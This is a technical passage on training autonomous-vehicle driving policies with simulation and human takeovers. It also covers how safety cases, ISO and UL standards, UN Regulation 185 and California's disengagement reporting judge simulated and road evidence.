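In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Daniel Fremont and colleagues compared how safely a self-driving car performed in simulation and on a real track. They used a simulator to choose tests, then repeated them on the track with a dummy in place of a pedestrian. Roughly six in ten of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than nine in ten of the safe ones remained safe. The simulator was useful for finding tests worth running on a track, but its individual predictions of danger were often wrong. The study also covered only one car and a few kinds of encounter.

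### Making a policy transfer

A policy can avoid relying on unrealistic simulator images if a separate network processes the camera image first. This network labels each part of the image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, or draws an overhead map, and the policy receives only the result. A labelled road looks much the same in CARLA as on a street. Matthias Müller and colleagues used this idea in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018). Their policy also chose points to drive to and left the steering to a conventional controller, which made the policy less dependent on the exact behaviour of the vehicle. After training in simulation, the policy drove a one-fifth-scale truck without further training. *PORF-DDPG* (2020), an early method that learned from human evaluations of the driving, also used labelled images and tested the policy in virtual and real environments.

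A policy that takes labels as input depends on the network that produces them. Simulated labels are normally perfect, but a real network might fail to detect a pedestrian for half a second. A policy trained only on perfect labels won't have learned to slow down when that happens. Researchers can prepare it by deleting or distorting some labels during training, but they need to know what kinds of errors to expect.

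Domain randomisation exposes the policy to many versions of the simulator instead of one. Before each drive, the program draws a set of properties ξ at random, such as the lighting, road texture, camera angle, tyre grip and steering delay. Training then looks for the policy π with the best average performance:

maximise E_ξ[*J*(π, ξ)]

where *J* is the expected total reward with those properties. If the range is wide enough, the real car may fall within it. Josh Tobin and colleagues showed in 2017 that this can work for vision. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

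Randomising over a wide range can make a policy too cautious. Suppose the simulated brakes vary between 6 and 9 metres per second squared. From 50 kilometres an hour, the car needs about 16 metres to stop with the weakest brakes and 11 with the strongest. A policy that can't tell which brakes it has must allow for 16 metres, so it will brake too early in most cars. Randomisation also can't prepare a policy for something nobody thought to vary, such as the Leaf overshooting by different amounts to the left and right.

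Training can continue on the real vehicle, where the images and dynamics are correct by definition. In 2018, Alex Kendall and colleagues trained a policy on a real car from the start, in a paper with the same title as KE:SAI's, *Learning to Drive in a Day*. The reward was the distance travelled before the safety driver took over, and the policy learned to follow a 250-metre stretch of road. Training on a real car suits slow speeds and quiet roads, though a policy can make its earliest mistakes in a simulator.

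Developers can also build the simulator from recordings of the real world. In 3D Gaussian splatting, a program represents a scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, and adjusts them until the picture drawn from each recorded camera position matches the photograph taken there. It stores vehicles and pedestrians separately from the background so that it can move them. When the policy steers away from the recorded path, the program draws what the cameras would have recorded from the new position. 4D versions also represent movement over time.

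The images are realistic only near the recorded path. *World Engine* reports visual faults when the simulated car strays far from that path, as it does when a policy swerves to avoid a collision. Realistic images also don't provide a way to judge the driving. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that many learned simulators predict images or other sensor data, while training requires an assessment of whether the car was safe, made progress and followed the rules.

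### Policies trained by takeover on real vehicles

The H-DSAC team, Li and colleagues at Tianjin University, avoided the transfer problem by training a new policy directly on a real vehicle. The vehicle drove on campus roads among pedestrians, bicycles and other traffic. The team converted its lidar data into 240 distance readings like those in MetaDrive, and also gave the policy the vehicle's speed, its lane position and the next 30 route points. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

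For the first 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved almost at random and the driver took over frequently. It then learned to drive straight, though its speed oscillated. The takeover rate rose sharply again at about 50,000 steps, when the team introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and surrounding vehicles. By 80,000 steps the policy could complete the training route without help. Training ended at 100,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that takes 2.8 hours, although the paper gives the duration as about two hours.

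In tests, the policy completed the training route, stopping for a crossing pedestrian. On a second route, it drove round an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy intersection. The paper gives no route lengths, speeds or number of test drives. If the policy drove each route once without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent per drive at 95 percent confidence. The trial is good evidence that takeover training is practical on a real vehicle, and it goes well beyond HG-DAgger's short drives among simulated obstacles. However, it provides very little evidence of how often the policy would fail.

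In *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their policy in simulation first. Their method uses several value networks to estimate how much better one action is than another, so that the policy can learn from a small number of imperfect human demonstrations. In three dangerous driving tasks, it improved sample efficiency by 167 percent over standard reinforcement learning and performed 14 percent better than an earlier human-guided method. These figures measure learning and performance on the tasks, not safety on the road. To transfer the policy to a real vehicle, they combined domain randomisation with a step that cleans up labelled images and maps them to a common form. They describe the deployment as successful, but without a distance driven or a count of takeovers, this shows only that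 the policy could run on the vehicle.

In *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Nature Communications, 2026), Haohan Yang and colleagues address a later stage, improving a policy that can already drive. Li, Lin and colleagues explain in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) that the approach uses small amounts of human driving to improve qualities such as consideration for other road users and the handling of rare cases. Their description does not include how far the improved vehicles drove or how often a safety driver had to step in, so readers cannot estimate the vehicles' failure rate from it.

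The main risk of continual learning is forgetting, as in the Atari experiments, but the order of training also matters. Li, Lin and colleagues trained programs that predict other road users' movements on four kinds of road layout, in all 24 possible orders. Order accounted for 65 to 91 percent of the variation in two standard measures, the error on the newest layout and the change in error on earlier ones. Nearly all of that effect came from which layout the program learned first. Repeated updates can also make a driving policy unstable. *World Engine* reports this for a fairly small policy, with 58 million parameters, over several rounds of further training.

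### Takeovers from production vehicles

Ren and colleagues had data on far more takeovers because it came from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Customers or safety testers supervised the cars, which recorded the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. About 36 percent of the problems concerned navigation, 34 percent lane changes and 22 percent obstacle avoidance. After discarding faulty recordings, the team had 11,162 segments, or up to 186 hours of driving.

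To allow for late and unnecessary takeovers, the researchers looked for a better path at each moment in the six seconds before each one:

1. The deployed model proposes 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, and the program makes three randomly stretched or compressed variants of each.
2. The program adds the path the car really took and five versions in which the driver's correction starts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds sooner.
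3. A scoring network rates all 134 candidates.
4. If the best one scores more than 0.1 higher than the recorded path, it becomes the training target. Otherwise the recorded path stays.
5. The driving model trains on these targets, as well as on unaltered recordings of normal driving.

If **p**(*s*) is the car's recorded position *s* seconds from now, a path with the correction moved Δ seconds earlier is

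**p**_Δ(*s*) = **p**(*s* + Δ) − **p**(Δ)

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the driver will start to steer left in two seconds. With Δ = 1.5, the shifted path turns left after half a second, 15 metres earlier, and may cross a kerb. Ren and colleagues show two cases in which shifted paths left the drivable area. The scoring network is meant to reject such paths.

The network learns from two signals. It mainly learns from normal driving and from the driver's actions after a takeover, where it should give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the seconds before a takeover, this signal has only a tenth of its usual weight, and training also lowers the recorded path's score relative to the others:

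*L* = log(1 + exp(*s*_rec − *s̄*))

Here *s*_rec is the score of the recorded path and *s̄* is a kind of average over the alternatives. If *s*_rec is 1.0 and *s̄* is 0.2, the loss is 1.17. If training lowers *s*_rec to −1.0, the loss falls to 0.26. The formula treats the takeover as a sign that something was wrong but doesn't specify which alternative was right, as TakeAD's preference pairs do.

The researchers checked the scoring network on 15,202 moments of expert driving. Over six seconds, the paths it chose averaged 1.56 metres from the expert's, compared with 5.00 metres for random choices and 0.33 metres for the closest candidates available. But these drives contained no takeovers. The network's choices matter most in the seconds before a takeover, when there is no recording of the right path to compare them with.

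For the final test, the team used takeovers it had kept out of training. It rebuilt the scenes with 4D Gaussian splatting and let the model drive through them, generating new camera and lidar data as the car moved. The table shows how many scenes each version passed, calculated from the published percentages. "Direct imitation" trains on the unaltered recorded paths, and "rule-based targets" uses fixed rules instead of the scoring network to choose among the candidates.

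| Situation | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Rule-based targets | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 211 | 227 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 135 | 146 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 43 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle, with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 24 | 25 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 28 | 34 |
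| All | 587 | 416 (70.9%) | 442 (75.3%) | 441 (75.1%) | 479 (81.6%) |

The full method passed 63 more scenes than the deployed model and 37 more than direct imitation. Direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed model when another vehicle cut in, perhaps because it copied late reactions. Direct imitation and the rule-based version passed almost the same number of scenes overall, but direct imitation passed fewer of the 49 obstacle scenes (19, compared with 24) and more of the junction scenes.

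The overall improvement also depends on the mix of scenes. Cut-ins make up 42 percent of the test, and the deployed model already handled most of them. If all five situations counted equally, success would rise from 59.9 to 75.1 percent, or 15 percentage points instead of 11. Neither figure applies to ordinary driving, since every scene comes from a takeover.

For the same reason, it is striking that the deployed model passed 71 percent of the scenes, even though a person had taken over in every one. Some of those takeovers were probably unnecessary. In others, the problem may have been one that the test doesn't detect, such as a missed turning, or the reconstruction may not have reproduced the original mistake. The test counts a scene as passed if the model's output is valid and the car does not hit a road user, obstacle or kerb, so it doesn't measure progress. In *World Engine*'s replay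 experiment, success went up and progress went down, which is a reason to measure both.

The other road users in these scenes repeat their recorded movements. That is a particular weakness for cut-ins, the largest category, because they depend heavily on how two drivers respond to each other.

Moving the corrections earlier seems to matter, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The success rate was 75.9 percent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, about the same as for direct imitation, and 81.5 percent with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. This may mean that drivers often respond about two seconds too late, but the difference could also be due to chance variation between training runs. The team compared these settings on the same scenes it used for the final result, so the best setting may have come out ahead partly by chance.

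The method also cannot correct perception errors, because training changed only the parts of the model that plan and choose a path, not those that interpret camera and lidar data. If a driver took over because the model had not detected a pedestrian, training on a better path would not help it detect the pedestrian.

*DTCCL* (2025) applies a similar idea to self-driving buses. It creates variations of the situations that led to disengagements and trains the planner to separate safe from unsafe behaviour. In experiments on urban bus routes, it improved overall planning performance by 48.6 percent compared with retraining directly on the data. Both studies suggest that takeover recordings are more useful after processing than as plain demonstrations, although the studies measure success too differently for their results to be compared.

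### World Engine on the road

*World Engine* tested its final policy on public roads, which Ren and colleagues did not do. It also searches recordings for situations in which the policy's planned path would cause a collision or leave the road, rather than learning from a driver's corrections. It reconstructs these situations, uses the learned traffic model to produce variations, and trains the policy on them by reinforcement learning. The reward covers safety, comfort and progress, and a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its original behaviour. This training allows the policy to try manoeuvres that no driver demonstrated, but the method depends on a handwritten reward and on the quality of the simulation.

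Each approach avoids a weakness of the other. Ren and colleagues trained on real sensor data and used reconstructed scenes only for testing, so their model could not learn the quirks of the reconstructions. In the public experiments for *World Engine*, the policy was trained and tested in reconstructed scenes, so some of its improvement could come from adapting to those quirks. Neither method can find a type of danger that never appears in the recordings.

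The developers then applied the method to a policy for Huawei's driving system that had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of real driving. They tested it in simulation, on the computer hardware used in the cars, over about 3,000 kilometres of short, eventful scenes. Collisions fell by 45.5 percent in 643 rare cut-in scenes. In 1,206 other rare scenes, they fell by 24.1 percent at intersections and by 15.8 percent with pedestrians and cyclists. Among the rare scenes, the improvement was smallest for pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour the traffic model reproduces least well, according to the developers. In nearly 11,000 ordinary scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 percent, so the extra training on rare events did not make everyday driving worse.

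In the road test in Shanghai, the car drove a 65-kilometre route of urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70-kilometre route through town and residential streets once at night. Over these 200 kilometres, the new policy had no disengagements and the original policy had one. That difference is too small to show that the new policy is safer. If the two were equally safe, a single disengagement would be equally likely to occur under either. The new policy's true disengagement rate could still be as high as one every 67 kilometres, at 95 percent confidence.

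The circumstances of the one disengagement are more informative than the count. A car in the next lane began to merge, apparently unaware of the test vehicle approaching from behind. The original policy tried to accelerate instead of making room, and the other driver had to abandon the lane change abruptly. The new policy slowed down early in a similar situation and passed safely, but that was a different encounter with a different driver. Replaying the recording of the first encounter would not show whether the new policy would have handled it better, because the other car would abandon its lane change even if the new policy left it room to merge.

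## How simulated evidence enters a safety case

Simulator tests, a staged encounter on a test track and 200 kilometres of road driving each cover a small part of the situations a self-driving car will meet. A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that the car is safe enough for a stated use. Simulated results can support that argument only if the developer also shows that the simulator is accurate enough for the claim being made.

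### Claims, arguments and evidence

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as specific to a particular application in a specified environment. For a self-driving car, that environment is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system for.

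Suppose a developer claims that a car stops for pedestrians at marked crossings in one town, in daylight and dry weather. The evidence is 2,000 simulated crossings without a collision, and the developer has to argue that those results apply to the real town. The developer might claim that simulated pedestrians step out as suddenly as real ones, and that the real camera and brakes perform as well as the simulated ones, with the camera detecting people at the same distance and the brakes being as strong. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, most of it from outside the simulator. If the developer later wants the car to drive at night, the claim about the camera needs new evidence before the 2,000 results can support any claim about night driving.

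### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the long-established safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software fault. But a learned policy can cause a crash while every part works as designed. In the Fail2Drive tests, for example, SimLingo drove into pedestrians walking along the lane. ISO 21448:2022 covers such hazards. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual obstacle, that expose a weakness in the system. They then redesign the system or restrict where it drives, and keep searching for unknown dangerous situations. Takeover training helps with that search because many takeovers begin with a triggering condition.

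ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. It covers the safety requirements for a learned component, the data used to train and test it, the analysis of its errors, and monitoring after release. For a takeover-trained policy, the data would include the supervisor's corrections, along with their delays and omissions.

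ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out how to evaluate an automated driving system scenario by scenario. Engineers derive critical scenarios from whatever could disturb the car's perception, its interaction with other traffic or its physical control. The standard's stated scope is limited-access highways, so a developer working on town junctions can use the method but can't rely on the standard to cover them.

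UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* lists the third edition, from March 2023, as the latest. The standard contains long lists of topics that a safety case should address, and design teams are expected to add their own. Its scope statement calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and it sets no maximum crash rate. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, and presents UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 as ways to fill the gap.

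None of these documents sets a general level of realism, so a developer who follows all of them still has to decide how realistic the simulator needs to be.

### How regulators judge a simulator

The United Nations method for assessing automated driving combines an audit with three kinds of test. The audit examines how the manufacturer manages safety during development and after sale. Virtual tests cover many variations of a situation, including ones too dangerous to stage. Track tests repeat some of these variations with the real vehicle, and road tests expose it to unscripted traffic.

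Authorities judge simulation results together with those from other tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the new UN regulation, under which assessors check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the safety case. A gap in the track tests might therefore be acceptable if simulation covers it. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this requirement, but the passages it quotes are explicit.

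Before simulated results count, the manufacturer has to show that its virtual toolchain is credible. The toolchain includes the models of the vehicle, sensors, roads and traffic, along with the software that runs the tests and scores them. The EU's rules name five properties to assess:

- capability, or what the toolchain can simulate and where its limits lie
- accuracy, or how closely its results match real measurements
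- correctness, or whether its code and data are sound
- usability, which includes the training of the people who run it
- fitness for purpose, or whether it suits the ODD and the safety question

Engineers first check that the simulator solves its equations correctly. They then vary the inputs to find which ones affect the result most, and compare simulated runs with real ones. For that comparison, they need measurements they did not use to tune the simulator, because a simulator will agree with the data it was fitted to.

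Elliot London, who works for the simulator vendor rFpro, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft UN rules require manufacturers to document their simulation toolchain's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate its numerical errors and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum fidelity, and the required quality depends on the risk involved.

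This flexibility makes sense, because the same error can be harmless or serious depending on the test. A simulator that misplaces the car by half a metre can still be used to test whether the policy takes the right exit from a roundabout, but not whether it leaves a metre of space when passing a cyclist. Without a fixed threshold, though, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same toolchain.

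### The law in December 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules on 24 June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains how they differ. UN Regulation 185 will be binding in places where authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, such as the European Union and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a second group of countries, including the United States, Canada and China, but has no legal force in any of them until that country adopts it into its own rules. Both require a manufacturer to submit a safety case based on simulation, track tests and road tests, and to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

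The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text of Regulation 185 on 30 July, giving them six months to respond. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Manufacturers will then have to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reported in June.

Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A workshop on implementation first met in October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents from the UN's vehicle-regulation meetings. The same month, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) summarises a European Commission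 suggestion for how authorities could run their own confirmatory tests, which could be virtual if they stay within what the toolchain can handle.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles sets criteria for judging manufacturers' results from virtual toolchains, according to its recitals on EUR-Lex, so credibility assessment is already part of EU law. Under the regulation, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit in March, but only for automated valet parking at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who stays responsible, has its own principles for assessing virtual toolchains, according to its text on EUR-Lex.

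Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act leaves the detailed tests to later regulations and to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, the government said it intended to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The existing *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling* covers safety cases for trials, but not the approval of vehicles for sale. Britain is a party to the agreement that Regulation 185 falls under.

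US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal approval before selling them. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), issued in January by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each country must complete its own process before the global regulation applies. In July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the update may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and the comment period runs until July 2027. US federal policy does not currently require manufacturers to prove that their simulators are credible.

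### A claim about junctions

A hypothetical team has trained a policy with human takeovers in MetaDrive for 40,000 steps, a little over an hour, and wants to use it in one town. One claim in its safety case is that, in daylight and dry weather, the car gives way at unsignalled junctions to everyone who has priority, and nobody has to brake hard or swerve because the car pulled out.

The training run supplies three kinds of evidence:

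- The takeover logs show mistakes that the policy made during training. Each entry describes a version of the policy that later training has changed, so a takeover in the tenth minute doesn't show that the finished policy still makes that mistake.
- The team can turn the logs into a list of hazards, such as pulling out in front of a motorcycle or stopping halfway across. The list leaves out anything that never came up in the hour and anything the supervisor missed.
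- Unaided tests show how the finished policy drives. If it passes 300 independent simulated junctions without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 1 percent. At a rate just under that limit, a car that crosses 200 junctions a day would still fail almost twice a day.

The 300 junctions may also be too similar. Suppose the team distinguishes three junction layouts, five kinds of road user with priority, three approach directions, three levels of visibility, four gap sizes and three speeds. That makes 1,620 combinations, and 300 tests can cover at most 19 percent of them. The team could instead measure how many pairs of values its tests include. About 25 well-chosen tests can include every pair, so the team could report complete coverage after trying less than 2 percent of the combinations. Those tests might include a fast cyclist, a cyclist behind a parked van and something fast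 behind a parked van, but not a fast cyclist behind a parked van.

Regulation 185 lets the manufacturer choose how to measure coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). In the passages Foretellix quotes, the safety case has to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". An assessor who sees only a coverage percentage can't judge how much the team tested.

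The team also needs to validate the simulator for this manoeuvre. Suppose the car has to travel 12 metres from a standstill to clear the junction. The simulated car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, so it takes about 3.5 seconds. If the policy has learned to accept a five-second gap, the car clears the junction with about 1.5 seconds to spare. If the real car accelerates at 1.6 metres per second squared and responds 0.4 seconds late, it needs almost 4.3 seconds, which cuts the margin to about 0.7 seconds. A general comparison of simulated and real driving could easily miss this difference, because it has little effect on ordinary driving in a lane. Measuring how the real car pulls away would take an afternoon on a track. Checking that simulated drivers react as the town's drivers do would take much longer, because it requires recordings of real junctions.

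The evidence does not cover sensor faults. MetaDrive gave the policy reliable distance readings, so neither the logs nor the tests show what happens if the readings from the left disappear for half a second. The UN rules require manufacturers to cover failures as well as normal and critical situations, so the team would have to delete or distort readings and repeat the junction tests.

Sandhu and colleagues note that the UN framework assumes a vehicle's software will not change its behaviour in real time by learning as it drives. The team therefore couldn't let the policy learn from customers' takeovers during a drive. It could collect the recordings, retrain the policy elsewhere and release the result as a software update. But the safety case would still describe the old version, and *World Engine* found that further training on ordinary drives made a policy worse in rare scenes, so the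 team would need to repeat the junction tests for every update and record which version produced each result.

Finally, someone other than the developers should supply the tests, because the developers will have looked at the results many times while choosing among versions of the policy. Some of the tests also have to take place in the town where the policy will drive. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) argues that tests in Greenwich and Coventry could not justify approving a system for a route in Milton Keynes that it has never driven. By that standard, a policy tested only on MetaDrive's generated roads has no local evidence to support it.

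### Assuring the learned component

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. If verification fails, the developers return to an earlier stage.

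AMLAS assumes supervised learning from a fixed dataset, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by treating the simulator as the source of the data and judging it by the criteria AMLAS applies to a dataset. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply the same kind of input as the real sensors, and training has to revisit important states often enough. The data stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they work.

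The researchers worked through an example in which a simulated wheeled vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The verification team ran random trials and a set of targeted trials in which the vehicle started near the obstacle. It also built a simplified probability model from 5,000 further trials and used it to calculate the success and collision rates.

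| Test | Trials | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | – | at least 60% | at most 20 | at most 10% |
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' random test | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' test near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Probability model | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The policy met every requirement on average but missed two when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage. The developers' own tests did not reveal the problem. The failure on time in unsafe zones is more convincing than the other failure, a result of 57.6 percent against a required 60. That result came from only 250 trials, so its margin of error is about six points and the true rate could easily be above 60. Sampling error makes the passes uncertain too. Even the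 result from 5,000 trials is too close to 60 percent to confirm that the policy meets the requirement.

The table's averages also don't show whether every mission met the requirement, which limits each one to 20 steps in unsafe zones. If half of the missions spent 5 steps there and half spent 26, the average would be 15.5, but half of the missions would break the limit.

The example doesn't test whether simulated results hold in reality, because the researchers assume that the simulator reproduces the vehicle and its environment perfectly. They plan a trial with a physical robot. The method also doesn't cover human supervisors separately, although its data criteria would apply to their corrections. The junction team could use these criteria to check whether its supervisor's corrections were right, whether they covered all the junction types, and whether most of them came from the first few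 minutes, when the policy drove worst.

### A rule-based safety layer

Developers can also add a program that checks each action of the finished policy and replaces dangerous ones, a technique called shielding. This resembles human takeover, but a program intervenes and remains active after training. Its rules can come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye published in 2017. RSS calculates safe distances from assumptions about how hard other drivers might brake or accelerate. Imrie and colleagues describe SARL, which combines reinforcement learning with an RSS-based layer during both training and driving.

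A simple rule for the junction would let the car pull out only if

*T* ≥ √(2*d*/*a*) + *m*

where *T* is the time until the nearest vehicle with priority arrives, *d* is the distance the car has to travel to clear the junction, *a* is its acceleration and *m* is a safety margin. With 12 metres, 2 metres per second squared and a margin of 1.5 seconds, *T* has to be at least five seconds. Engineers can check this rule by hand, which they can't do with a neural network, and it stays the same when the policy is retrained.

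The rule can fail if its inputs are incomplete or wrong. A vehicle covers 69 metres in five seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, and 97 metres at 70. If a hedge limits the view to 50 metres, the sensors may detect no traffic even though a car is three seconds away. The rule would then have to treat the hidden part of the road as occupied, and the car might wait there for a very long time unless it could edge forward to see more. The layer would also repeat the policy's perception errors if both used the same detector, so a separate sensor adds more protection than a second rule.

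Stopping can also be unsafe. Once the car is six metres into the junction, an emergency stop leaves it across the path of the traffic it should have given way to. A layer that can only brake has to decide before the car enters.

A cautious layer might also intervene too often, which could cause rear-end collisions. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of takeover rules, the constant-velocity rule missed very few collisions but also called for a takeover in more than half of the episodes that ended without a collision. The rule used exact positions from the simulator and never controlled the car, so the experiment shows how many dangers the rule detected but not how many crashes it would have prevented.

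Once a layer is added, the safety claim covers the policy and the layer together, so the team has to test them together. It should also test the policy alone to find out how much it depends on the layer. A policy trained with the layer switched on might learn to pull out regardless of traffic and rely on the layer to stop it, much as HACO's policy learned to head for the edge of the road when it was not penalized for takeovers.

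### Paperwork

Critics object that a safety case can become a document written to get approval, with little effect on the product. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found the safety case full of errors, with about 40 percent of the hazards still open and another 30 percent unclassified. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that the format itself encourages this, since people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

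The new UN rules are open to this objection because they contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative explained in March that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass or fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In September, Britain pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provision for assessing some of its requirements. A manufacturer could respond to such a requirement with a written claim that nobody is obliged to check.

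Errors can also survive in a technical document that looks rigorous. In the formal properties that Imrie and colleagues print for their vehicle, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped. As written, the properties require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60 percent of missions. The published results match the intended meaning, so this is almost certainly a write-up error. A full safety case for a car would contain far more properties like these, and a reviewer would have to read them closely to catch such a mistake.

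Fixed tests are an alternative to a safety case, and the EU's valet parking rules include some. In one, the automated car must give way to another vehicle that reaches a junction at about the same time. Such a test is easy to check, and its result is hard to dispute. But a manufacturer can prepare for a published test, as developers do for Bench2Drive's public routes, and one encounter in a car park shows little about how the car would handle a fast cyclist behind a van. A safety case at least requires the manufacturer to explain why its tests are sufficient, which gives an assessor a specific argument to challenge.

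For that defence to work, assessors must challenge it with tests the developers haven't seen, and they must have the authority to refuse approval. The York example supports using hidden tests, though it is a single simulated exercise. Nobody knows yet how strict authorities will be under Regulation 185, because none has approved a car under it.

Monitoring after sale provides a further check if the manufacturer states in advance what would prove the safety case wrong. For the junction claim, the manufacturer could record how often a vehicle with priority has to brake hard after the car pulls out. If the rate exceeded the limit in the safety case, the manufacturer would have to withdraw the claim and stop the car from using those junctions until it found the cause.

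## What takeover rates and road mileage show

People often judge a self-driving car's safety by how often a supervisor takes over on real roads and how many miles the car has driven there without a serious crash. The takeover rate depends on the supervisor's behaviour as well as the policy's. Serious crashes are so rare that a car can drive millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than an average driver.

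### How California counted disengagements

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as an exit from automated driving because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The second condition required judgement, so companies might differ on whether to report a test driver braking for a wobbling cyclist who then rode on normally.

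According to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published in February, the reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to open a service to the public. A company that moves its easiest routes from testing to public service therefore removes them from its disengagement rate, which can rise even if the cars drive as well as before. The amount of testing also changes. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, about twice the 4.5 million reported for the year before in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

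The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, but people use them that way. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog noted that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had 244 disengagements in 2025, up from 103 in 2024, and called this a poor sign for a planned robotaxi service. Nuro drove 157,561 miles in 2025, averaging one disengagement every 646 miles. The increase could reflect worse driving, more miles, harder streets or more cautious test drivers.

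California adopted new rules in April 2026 that drop disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The old legal definition of a disengagement was narrower, which suggests that companies did not all count the same events.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists what companies will report instead, including system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. The February proposal defined hard braking as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more.

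These measures may miss some mistakes by a learned policy. The California DMV's draft text defines a system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". Pulling out in front of a cyclist once may not count as a system failure under this definition. If the test driver steers away without braking hard, or the street has a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, the event may not count as hard braking either.

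### Why a takeover rate falls

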